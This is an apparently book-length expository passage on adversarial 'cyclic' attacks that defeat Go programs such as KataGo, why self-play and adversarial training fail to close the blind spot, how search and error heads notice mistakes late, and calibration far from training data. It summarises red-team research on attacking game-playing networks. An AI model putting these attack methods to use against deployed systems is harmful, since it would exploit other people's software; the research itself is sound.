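Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack himself without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on a public server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat any opponent. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against ELF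 OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent.

David Wu, who created KataGo, tested ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He suggests that the adversary's win rates against other programs are low mostly because it trained only against KataGo.

Different teams built these programs, but they all used convolutional neural networks (explained below) and self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In a ring position, a second program of this kind would probably make the same mistake as the first, which limits the obvious safeguard of checking one program against another.

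### Why rings cause errors

According to Wu, the network has learned a way of counting liberties that works for ordinary groups but fails for rings. In a *convolutional* network, each layer computes new numbers for every point on the board from the previous layer's numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours, so information moves mostly one step per layer. A natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way.

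In simplified form, let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and $m_i^{(t)}$ the total that this stone passes on at layer $t$, starting from zero. Then

$$m_i^{(t)} = \ell_i + m_{i-1}^{(t-1)}$$

In a line of stones, the first stone has no neighbour behind it, so the total stops growing once it includes every stone up to $i$. In a ring, there is always another stone behind, so the total keeps growing. For a ring of 20 stones with 6 liberties, the total reaches 6 after 20 layers and 12 after 40. The network would treat a group that is about to run out of liberties as very safe. A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

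One commentator doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo correctly solves other problems in which a group has liberties in its interior. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because it shows that interior liberties do not cause the errors. In many of the misjudged positions, editing the board to break the ring removed the error, even if the inner group remained surrounded. It also made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside. Wu was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right, though perhaps not in its details.

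Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error inside the network. They compared positions containing the ring with copies in which moving or recolouring one or two stones had broken it. These changes did not affect who was winning or the best move. However, two sets of numbers in the 26th of about 40 layers changed across the whole board, and no earlier layer showed anything comparable. Moving a stone when the ring was already broken had no such effect. The same two sets also differed between the original network and a later version trained on ring positions.

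The network's internal numbers differ between a ring and a nearly identical group that is not one. This fits Wu's explanation but does not prove it, because the comparison does not show that the network counts a liberty twice, and the error may begin in earlier layers. In principle, a monitor could watch these numbers and warn of a ring, but the researchers found the difference only because they already knew which positions to compare.

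Rings may also break more than one of the network's rules. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example involving *eyes*, the enclosed empty points that protect a group. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Some apparent eyes are false because the stones around them are not properly connected, so the opponent can capture some of those stones. A common rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, the stones can be connected around the loop, so an eye that looks false may be real. This mistake would make a safe ring look weak, the opposite of the error caused by double-counting liberties. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why neural networks misjudge these positions.

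### Why self-play left the error in place

Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. When one occurs in a professional game, it usually makes the news in the Go world. A method of counting that ignores rings is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time, so training is unlikely to replace it. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

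In self-play, neither copy has much incentive to play toward such positions either, because both evaluate the ring as safe and setting up the attack requires giving up most of the board first. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that always playing an opponent of equal strength that reasons the same way may discourage exploration.

This may explain why AlphaZero's delusions disappeared while KataGo's error remained. Self-play can correct a misjudgement if the program keeps reaching positions where it occurs and sometimes loses because of it. AlphaGo's 100 known errors may have met these conditions, though Silver does not say how often such positions came up in training.

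More self-play training does not seem to help. Tseng and colleagues trained two new networks by self-play and tested saved versions of each against the original adversary. Both became vulnerable early in training, and more so as they grew stronger. Wang and colleagues found that their finished adversary did much worse against a very early KataGo network than against later ones. They think the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save its groups, even though it was no better at recognising the danger.

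### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. But when Wang and colleagues resumed the adversary's training, it learned a slightly different cyclic attack and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

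Tseng and colleagues examined later versions of KataGo with this defence and built two defences of their own. One was *iterated adversarial training*, in which KataGo and an adversary take turns learning to beat each other. The other replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, a design that lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows the results, with the computation used for each attack as a share of the computation used to train the program it targeted.

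| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
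| Iterated adversarial training | Cyclic, small inner group | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Iterated adversarial training | Cyclic, small inner group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The *gift attack* exploits the rule against repeating an earlier board position, rather than a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, after which KataGo needs to capture one stone back. The rule forbids that recapture because it would recreate an earlier position, so the adversary's dead group comes back to life. The error is odd because KataGo trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack becomes much less effective once KataGo searches beyond about 1,000 visits, probably because the trap is only a few moves deep.

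In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which led KataGo to form a larger, elongated ring and was more successful than the cyclic attack it replaced. Pelrine copied this attack on his third attempt, against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

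Iterated adversarial training was meant to exhaust such variations but did not. Over nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In each round, it soon won more than 95% of games against that adversary at 256 visits. It could also still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, so it had not forgotten what it learned. But the adversary trained after the ninth round won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, using a small group inside the ring.

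The defence made some attacks harder. Another new adversary, trained with only 5% as much computation as the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. More rounds might help further, but finding attacks takes a lot of computation. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries' training used 18 times as much computation as KataGo's. The defended program was also slightly weaker at ordinary Go, though still superhuman.

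The vision transformer was trained to test whether the vulnerability came from using convolutional networks. It learned from scratch by self-play, and at 32,768 visits it played roughly as well as the best humans. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A version with further training won 78% at 65,536 visits. The share of computation in the table is high partly because the transformer had trained only briefly. The further training alone took less computation than training the transformer.

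In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 search visits. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, it gave White 1.7%, which was about right. This counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on passing information between neighbouring points, since a transformer is not limited to that. It does not affect his other point, that rings were rare in the training games. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

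Despite the transformer's different architecture, self-play left it with another weakness known from KataGo. Early versions of KataGo played the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously complicated corner opening, badly, so Wu added hand-picked positions from it to the training. The transformer's training did not include them. It misplayed the opening against the professional Ryan Li and lost, then won a second game in which he agreed to avoid that opening.

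These results show that training can stop a known attack fairly easily but protects poorly against variations of it. Those variations hardly matter to a human who understands the danger, who can usually capture the small group inside the ring before the ring itself falls, whatever the ring's size or position. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider variety of attacks, or having a population of different programs learn from each other. They also suggest letting a program keep learning while an adversary probes it, since all the adversaries here practised against an opponent that could not adapt.

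### KataGo's present state

It is uncertain how vulnerable KataGo still is in 2026. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to the added examples, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Fights between groups can vary in the number of liberties, the size of the eyes and the number of groups, among other things, so there are far too many combinations to cover with examples. He therefore expects some arrangements will still defeat the network.

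The interview is undated, and the interviewer says only that the original research was done "a year or two ago", so the interview may describe an older version of KataGo. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, the month the KataGo project began releasing stronger networks of a larger design.

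## How game-playing programs check their own judgement, and why they notice errors late

In the games KataGo lost to the cyclic attack, and in AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol, each program searched ahead and estimated its chance of winning at every move. But the estimate fell only some time after the decisive mistake.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

Lee had White in the fourth game, so he played the even-numbered moves. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. Lee then played move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones, which led to AlphaGo's mistake at move 79. AlphaGo played three more moves before its estimated chance of winning, which had been around 70%, "dived" at move 87. Hassabis reported this in a tweet quoted by NPR (2016), but did not say how far the estimate fell. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

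The probability that a human would play a given move could have provided an earlier warning. Google reported that, based on its data, this probability was 1 in 10,000 for move 78, so an alarm for improbable moves would have gone off before AlphaGo's mistake. But Google gave the same figure for AlphaGo's own move 37 in the second game, which AlphaGo won, so a very improbable move can also be very good for the program.

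The low probability may explain why AlphaGo had not prepared for the wedge, since the search rarely visits moves to which the policy gives a low probability. It does not explain the mistake itself, because once Lee had played the wedge, the search started from the new position and the move's earlier probability no longer mattered. A participant in the Go forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* posted a chart showing that AlphaGo spent the usual minute or so on move 79 and longer on move 87. If the chart is right, the surprising move did not make AlphaGo search for longer, but the drop in its estimate may have.

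In game 5, AlphaGo's steady estimate of its chance of winning was correct. At move 58, it made an exchange that let Lee kill a group of its stones, which looked like another blunder. The professional player Fan Hui later studied AlphaGo's data and found that its estimate had barely changed. Fan writes in *Challenge Match* that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4". The estimate passed 70% by move 68 and reached 92% by move 144, and AlphaGo won. During play, nothing in the estimate distinguished this justified confidence from the mistaken confidence of game 4.

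### KataGo's estimate in cyclic games

Wang and colleagues found that when KataGo lost to the cyclic adversary, its estimated chance of winning often collapsed from over 99% just one move before the ring was captured. In some games the estimate swung widely before settling. In one randomly chosen game, it swung suddenly between moves 248 and 272, during a fight that involved the rule against repeating a position. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. The adversary was far weaker at Go but, unlike KataGo, had trained on games of this kind.

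An average over many games seems to show a much earlier warning. Wang and colleagues measured the error in KataGo's estimate with the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. If KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning and then loses, $q$ is 0.01 and the error is 4.6. With an estimate of 50%, the error would be 0.69. In the games KataGo lost, the average error was high for most of the game but came close to the level of ordinary self-play about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

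The two findings are compatible because one counts back from the capture of the ring and the other from the end of the game, and play probably continued for dozens of moves after the capture. Wang and colleagues do not report this interval, but the size of the loss supports the inference. If KataGo had still put its chance of winning at 99% in only a tenth of these games, those games alone would have added 0.46 to the average loss. The average could approach its normal level only once the estimate had collapsed in nearly all of the games. If the collapse usually happens one move before the capture, the ring had nearly always been captured, or was about to be, 40 to 50 moves before the end.

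KataGo can save the ring only if it notices the danger by its last chance to respond. The researchers located this point in 25 games that KataGo lost with about 1,600 visits per move and 25 that it lost with ten million. To measure how long before the capture it came, they counted the moves in the fastest possible capture, plus any delaying moves that KataGo actually played. The average was 6.4 moves in the first set and 8.4 in the second. A collapse one move before the capture therefore comes several moves too late. In a real game, the delay can be longer because both sides also play elsewhere. In one of Pelrine's games against a KataGo bot, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, but the bot resigned only at move 237, when it lost the ring.

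### Why the estimate turns late

Search can correct a wrong value estimate if it reaches positions that the value head evaluates correctly. In a cyclic game, most of those positions come after the ring has been captured and its stones removed from the board. A small example with invented numbers shows why the search reaches them so late.

Suppose the value head returns 0.98 (a 99% chance of winning) for every position where KataGo still has the ring, and −0.9 (5%) once the opponent has captured it. The search spends 300 visits on a candidate move elsewhere on the board. The opponent can refute that move in a sequence of five moves, counting both sides: an enclosing move, KataGo's reply, a second enclosing move, another reply, and the capture. The policy head gives each enclosing move a probability of only 1%, because such moves usually achieve nothing. It gives each reply and the capture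 50%.

While all the evaluations are equal, the search rule spreads visits roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. The share of visits that reaches the capture is therefore about

$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = \frac{1}{80{,}000}$$

With 300 visits, the search does not look far enough ahead, so the average stays at 0.98. The remaining line gets shorter as the opponent plays the enclosing moves on the real board.

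| Moves from KataGo's move to the capture | Share of visits that reach the capture | Outcome with 300 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 80,000 | Missed, estimate stays at 99% |
| 3 | 1 in 400 | Probably missed, estimate stays at 99% |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | Found almost immediately |

When the capture is one move away, the first visit evaluates the position after KataGo's move and returns 0.98. The second visit tries the capture, the most probable reply, and returns −0.9. This is the best result for the opponent, so the search keeps returning to it. After ten visits the average is $(0.98 - 9 \times 0.9)/10 \approx -0.71$, or a 14% chance of winning. If the ring can no longer be saved, KataGo's other moves score just as badly, and its overall estimate drops sharply.

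This also explains why the collapse is sudden. Until a visit reaches the capture, the value head gives every position along the way the same wrong score, so examining more of them provides no evidence of danger. Once one does, the search returns to the line, and the averages fall from the bottom of the tree upwards.

Measurements on real positions fit this account. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo lost. In each position, KataGo had its last chance to win but played the wrong move at 1,600 visits. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

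KataGo also needed large searches to find some short lines. In six other positions, the capture came just three moves after the decisive one, but KataGo solved none of them with 5,000 visits. It solved five with 500,000 visits, and the sixth took between 1 and 2.5 million. A search of 5,000 visits can easily look three moves ahead along lines KataGo rates as plausible, so the visits probably went to other lines.

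An adversary can also train against a program that searches more. The adversary that had practised against stronger search won with traps that took longer to close, and none of the 25 games sampled at ten million visits had a trap shorter than five moves. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits for each, about a hundred times the search used in typical tournaments between programs. It still chose a losing move in all five.

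Low policy probabilities also cause errors in positions without rings. KataGo's documentation shows three positions in which an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%, respectively. With the values from the earlier example, where an unvisited move's bonus had to make up a difference of 0.2, the search would visit other moves about five million times before first trying a move with a probability of 0.008%.

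Training can make this worse. If the search consistently undervalues a tactic, it visits the tactic rarely, and the policy head learns from those visits to give it an even lower probability. KataGo counters this in several ways during training. It slightly evens out the policy's probabilities before searching. It directs half of its random noise at moves whose probabilities are low but still well above those of most legal moves. It also copies a position into the training data more often when the search's choice differed sharply from the policy's, which helps only if the search found the better move.

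### KataGo's estimate of its own error

KataGo has a part of its network that predicts how wrong its value estimate is. The prediction is for the short term, about the next six turns on a full-sized board, where a turn is one move by either player. Let $u_t$ be the network's prediction at turn $t$ of how the search will evaluate the game over that period, and let $V_{t'}$ be the value that the search actually reported at turn $t'$. The *error head* learns to predict

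$$e_t = \Big(u_t - (1-\lambda)\sum_{t' \ge t} \lambda^{\,t'-t}\, V_{t'}\Big)^2, \qquad \lambda \approx \tfrac{5}{6}$$

The sum is a weighted average of the search's values from turn $t$ onwards, with each turn weighted five sixths as much as the one before. The error head therefore predicts how far the network's estimate will be from the search's value a few turns later. Training on this target does not change $u_t$, which has a separate target. A similar head predicts the error in the expected score.

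During a game, KataGo uses the error head to weight its visits. An evaluation with a high predicted error counts as only a fraction of a visit in the averages, while an evaluation with a very low predicted error counts as more than one visit. According to the documentation, the predicted error is low in calm positions, rises sharply when a fight breaks out, and falls again when the fight is resolved. This description is based on looking at positions by hand, not on a measured test.

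KataGo introduced the weighting in June 2021, along with a change to the constant $k$, which controls how widely the search explores. The search now explores more in positions where its evaluations vary a lot and less where they are stable. The two changes made KataGo about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous release, or 50 points stronger than that release with the best fixed value of $k$. A 75-point gain means winning about 61% of games against the older version.

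Another method corrects errors that recur within a single search. The same local sequence of moves often appears in many branches of the search tree, and the network may overrate it each time. KataGo groups positions by the last two moves and by the pattern of stones in the 5-by-5 area around the last one. For each position in a group, it compares the network's evaluation with the average result of the search beneath that position. It then subtracts 35% of the group's average error from the network's evaluations of positions in that group. If the network has overrated a tactic by 0.2 in the branches searched so far, later evaluations of that tactic fall by 0.07. This method made KataGo 30 to 60 Elo points stronger.

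### Why these checks can miss a blind spot

The Elo gains show that the checks improve ordinary play. They are weaker evidence about blind spots, because both methods treat the search result as correct. KataGo's documentation reports no test of the error head on cyclic positions, so we have to infer how the head behaves there from its training target.

Suppose the network and the search both evaluate a ring position at 0.98, and the search's value drops to −0.95 only when the capture is near. If the drop comes 30 turns later, the turns after it make up 0.4% of the average in the formula. The target is then less than 0.0001, so training would push the error head to predict almost no error in the network's estimate. If the drop comes ten turns later, those turns make up 16% of the average and the target is about 0.1. Even a perfectly trained error head would therefore signal the danger only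 shortly before the search's own value dropped.

Such an error head might still give a warning early enough to help. The last chance to save the ring often came about six to eight moves before the capture, and by then its target would be well above zero. But KataGo would have had to learn the connection from self-play, where large rings are rare. On unfamiliar positions, the error head is as untested as the value head, and it depends on the same internal features.

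The weighting could even strengthen a confident mistake, since an evaluation with a low predicted error counts as more than one visit. Adjusting $k$ has a similar drawback. If all the evaluations are close to 99%, they hardly vary, so KataGo narrows its search when a wider one might have found the capture. The correction of repeated errors begins only after some branch has reached the bad result, and a 5-by-5 pattern cannot contain a large ring.

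KataGo had these methods well before Wu began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, so the version that the adversary defeated probably used them. The methods did not prevent its losses, but the losses alone do not show whether the error head gave any warning. One could test this with the pairs of positions that Wang and colleagues used to examine the network's internals, in which moving or recolouring one or two stones breaks the ring. If the error head detects the danger, its output should be clearly higher when the ring is intact.

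### When the two heads disagree

In a ring position, the value head overrates the ring and the policy head underrates the moves that would reveal the danger, so comparing them gives little warning. In other positions, one head can be right when the other is wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports many such cases in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program trained in the style of AlphaZero.

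Its network processes a position in 15 layers before the policy head produces move probabilities. To see which move each intermediate layer favoured, Sandmann and colleagues fed that layer's output directly to the policy head. They used chess puzzles with one clearly winning line. They call a puzzle *forgotten* if an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output ranked another move higher. Using the same selection criteria for both groups, they collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 forgotten ones.

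The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network most often replaced the correct move with a quiet one. But in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the errors to a learned preference for safe play, which suits most positions but not these. They found that the later layers increasingly favoured moves that kept the player's own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats. When they altered the network's internal numbers at one late layer so that reducing the opponent's threats mattered less, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that the original had solved, so the preference was useful in some positions.

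The training objective was also not the cause. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average. The policy head would have learned to prefer the solution if these positions had come up in training, but they most likely never did.

This is more promising for self-checking than the cyclic games, because the network already contains evidence of its mistake. A monitor could use the value head to evaluate the position after each legal move, typically about 35 in chess, and raise an alarm when the move it rates highest differs from the policy's choice. It would raise an alarm in at least 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, because in those the value head rates the correct move above the policy's choice. But this figure covers only puzzles that the policy got wrong, so it doesn't show how often the heads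 disagree when the policy is right. A monitor that raised false alarms at every other move would be of little use.

Tree search already acts on such disagreements, and with enough search Leela does solve the forgotten puzzles. It needs more visits than it would using the second-to-last layer's move probabilities, because the final layer lowers the correct move's probability.

### Where search makes up for a wrong value estimate

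The opposite error also occurs: the policy head suggests a good move, but the value head misjudges the result. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, examined a program for problems in which one side must save a group of stones. In one classic problem, White has to sacrifice three stones in the corner. The policy head ranked the right first move second, with a probability of 0.11, but after that move the value head rated Black's position 0.99 on a scale from −1 to +1, although White was winning. The search gradually lowered Black's value to −0.95 and solved the problem.

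In another problem, Black wins by letting White capture some stones and then capturing White's stones in return. The network again gave the losing side 0.99 after one of the moves, and the search again overcame the error. Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns were too rare in the training data.

Unlike KataGo in an ordinary game, this search could follow a line until the group was either captured or, under the rules of Go, safe against any number of opponent moves in a row. The result was then proven, so the program no longer needed the value head. It could also ignore moves too far away to matter. A faster version stored proven local patterns and reused them wherever they recurred, which cut the search from 251,137 positions to 22,992 on the first problem and from 522,342 to 46,557 on the second. Even so, the faster version solved only 83 of 106 problems when given five minutes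 for each.

*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) shows how the benefit of search changes over the course of a game. The program plays Pokémon battles in which each player controls two creatures at a time, both players choose their moves simultaneously, and chance affects the results. A battle usually lasts 5 to 20 turns. Yu took 33 positions from late in the game and calculated a reliable range for the true value of each. For the least accurate network, 79% of the direct estimates fell outside this range. After a search of ordinary size, the values fell inside it for every network tested. A search only one turn deep helped much less, and its errors followed the network's.

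In about 36,000 positions from self-play, one of the early networks overestimated its results by an average of 0.12 on a scale from −1 to +1. The error was 0.28 in the first two turns and only 0.01 after the seventh. Neither more training nor deeper search removed this early overestimate. Yu also retrained a later value head on actual results alone, but its average estimate for positions that were certain losses was still +0.22. Yu attributes the problem to gaps in what self-play covers, and also suspects that chance makes each result a poor guide to the quality of a position.

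Yu also measured the searched estimates in games against human players, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of winning and the result (1 for a win and 0 for a loss), so lower is better. Search improved the overall score from 0.214 to 0.171. The searched estimate scored 0.10 from the eighth turn onwards but 0.22 in the first three turns, compared with 0.25 for a constant prediction of 50%. Some of that early error is unavoidable because the outcome is still open, but the optimism in self-play shows that some of it is a consistent misjudgement, which is largest when the search is furthest from a real result.

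## Confidence and uncertainty away from the training data

KataGo's 99% estimates of winning games it went on to lose and the overly optimistic early estimates of Yu's Pokémon program are failures of *calibration*, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Anyone with a record of forecasts and results can measure calibration, but the record comes from conditions the system has already met, and the system's confidence matters most when conditions change.

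### What a calibration test covers

Take a question with two possible answers. Let $h(x)$ be the probability of "yes" that a model gives for the input $x$, and let $Y=1$ mean that the answer really is yes. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, defines the model as calibrated if, for every probability $p$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid h(X)=p) = p$$

In other words, the answer is yes for 90% of the inputs to which the model gives 0.9. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers usually sort its $N$ predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

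$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here conf is a group's average confidence and acc is the share of its predictions that were right. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 90% and gets 540 (90%) right. It makes another 400 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 240 (60%) right. Confidence matches accuracy in the first group and exceeds it by 10 percentage points in the second. The second group makes up 40% of the predictions, so the error is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

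A model can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it predicts the overall frequency of each outcome for every input. For example, a Go program that rated every position at 50% in games between equal players would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings would not distinguish winning positions from losing ones.

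Both formulas average over the inputs in the record, so a good result does not guarantee good calibration on other inputs. A classifier might give 90% confidence to clear and blurred photographs alike, but be right about every clear one and only half of the blurred ones. If 80% of the photographs are clear, it is right 90% of the time and perfectly calibrated. In fog, when 80% are blurred, it is right only 60% of the time, with the same 90% confidence. If the fog produces a kind of image that never occurred in the record, the test puts no limit on the error for those images.

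Averaging calibration error over all games also hides rare blind spots. Wu estimates that large vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of Go games. Even if KataGo misjudged every one with full confidence, they could add at most 0.001 to its calibration error.

*Temperature scaling*, the standard repair, has the same limit. A classifier's last layer produces a number for each class, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $e^{z_k}/\sum_r e^{z_r}$. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$ before this step. Developers choose the $T$ that works best on familiar data held back from training, then use it for every input, including unfamiliar ones.

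*Conformal prediction* returns a set of answers that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%, whatever the model. But the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains that the guarantee requires new cases to be statistically interchangeable with the earlier cases used to set the size of the sets. It also holds only on average, so it can fail for a particular kind of input. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a weighted version that still works when the frequency of inputs changes, provided one can estimate how much more or less common each has become. No such estimate exists for an input that had no chance of occurring before.

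### Chance and missing knowledge

The same probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the situation itself. If a Pokémon attack hits 70% of the time, a million more recorded battles would not make its next result easier to predict. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Go has no chance in its rules, so the position determines whether a ring of stones can escape capture. If a program cannot predict the outcome, more examples of rings would reduce its uncertainty.

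An agent can only weigh the odds and act when its uncertainty is aleatoric, but when the uncertainty is epistemic, it might do better to look again, search longer or hand over to a human.

Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variation may count as one kind or the other depending on the model and its inputs. For example, whether the car in front will turn looks like chance to a system whose camera resolution is too low to show the car's indicator, but a system that can see the indicator could learn to predict the turn.

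### Near-certainty far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a common class of networks, confidence rises rather than falls in the limit as inputs move further from the training data.

A *ReLU* unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network reduces to one linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ is a matrix with a row for each class and $a$ is a list of constants. The network therefore divides the possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

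Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $t$. The inputs $tx$ lie along a straight line, which crosses a finite number of boundaries and then stays in one region for ever. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the one that rises fastest pulls away from the others. For almost every $x$ there is thus a class $k$ with

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(tx)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(tx)}} = 1$$

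The theorem requires only that no two rows of $V$ are identical in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

With two classes and a logit difference of $0.8t$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.8t})$. It is 69% at $t=1$ and 98% at $t=5$, although the network may have no training data near $t=5$. Temperature scaling only delays the rise. With $T=2$, the difference is $0.4t$ and the confidence reaches 98% at $t=10$.

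This depends on the classifier's architecture. Hein and colleagues also examine *radial basis function* networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink as the input gets farther from each training example. When the input is far from every example, all the logits are close to zero, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$.

A ReLU network can behave similarly if it has an extra class that means "none of these", as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) propose in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. The extra class's logit depends on the squares of the network's internal features, so it eventually outgrows the other logits, which are linear in those features. The table shows the example above with an extra class whose logit is $0.1t^2$.

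| Distance $t$ | Confidence | With $T=2$ | With the extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 60% | 51% |
| 5 | 98% | 88% | 81% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 98% | 12% |

At $t=5$ the extra class does not yet dominate, and the network is still 81% confident. The proof covers only inputs far enough from the training data, so Rashid and colleagues also train the extra class on a separate collection of outliers to detect nearer ones. Outlier training alone is not enough. In their two-dimensional illustration, the confidence of a network that relied on it alone first fell with distance from the data and then rose again.

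The theorem also applies to fewer cases than its wording suggests. Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale an image up for ever, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not directly apply to images. Rashid and colleagues add that *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales a layer's numbers to a standard size for each input, keeps the logits within bounds. A network with bounded logits can still be very confident, since a logit difference of 8 already means 99.97% confidence. The theorem does not explain KataGo's confidence in ring positions either, because every point on a Go board is empty, black or white, so a ring is no larger an input than any other position.

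### Drift towards a constant guess

Experiments with less extreme inputs often show confidence falling. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less familiar, networks' predictions often moved towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input at all. Formally, this is the constant $f^*$ with the lowest average training error:

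$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the correct answers in the training data and $L$ is the error measure. For an ordinary classifier, the best constant prediction is each class's share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, that prediction gives each class 10%, the lowest confidence possible with ten classes.

Kang and colleagues tested the pattern on eight datasets of images and text, with three error measures and both convolutional networks and transformers. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small separate model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily that model succeeded, the closer the main network's predictions were to the best constant.

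Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's internal features. Training tunes each layer's weights to respond to the features of familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input produces features that match the weights less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the *biases*, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the trained networks they examined, these constants alone produced something close to $f^*$.

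Both results can hold for the same network. A poor match with the weights reduces the signal by some factor, while scaling the input increases it without limit. If an unfamiliar direction cut the logit difference in the earlier example to a tenth, or $0.08t$, confidence would be only 52% at $t=1$ but 98% at $t=50$. Kang and colleagues measured shifts that keep pixel values within their normal range, such as noise, rotation and sketches in place of photographs, whereas Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit.

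The theorem means that no confidence threshold can catch every strange input. A simple range check would often catch the inputs it describes, such as a sensor reading a thousand times the usual size. The drift is more useful in everyday practice, because falling confidence does indicate unfamiliarity on average. It is not reliable for a single input, and Kang and colleagues found that it can fail for adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause errors. The Go positions in the cyclic attack are adversarial inputs.

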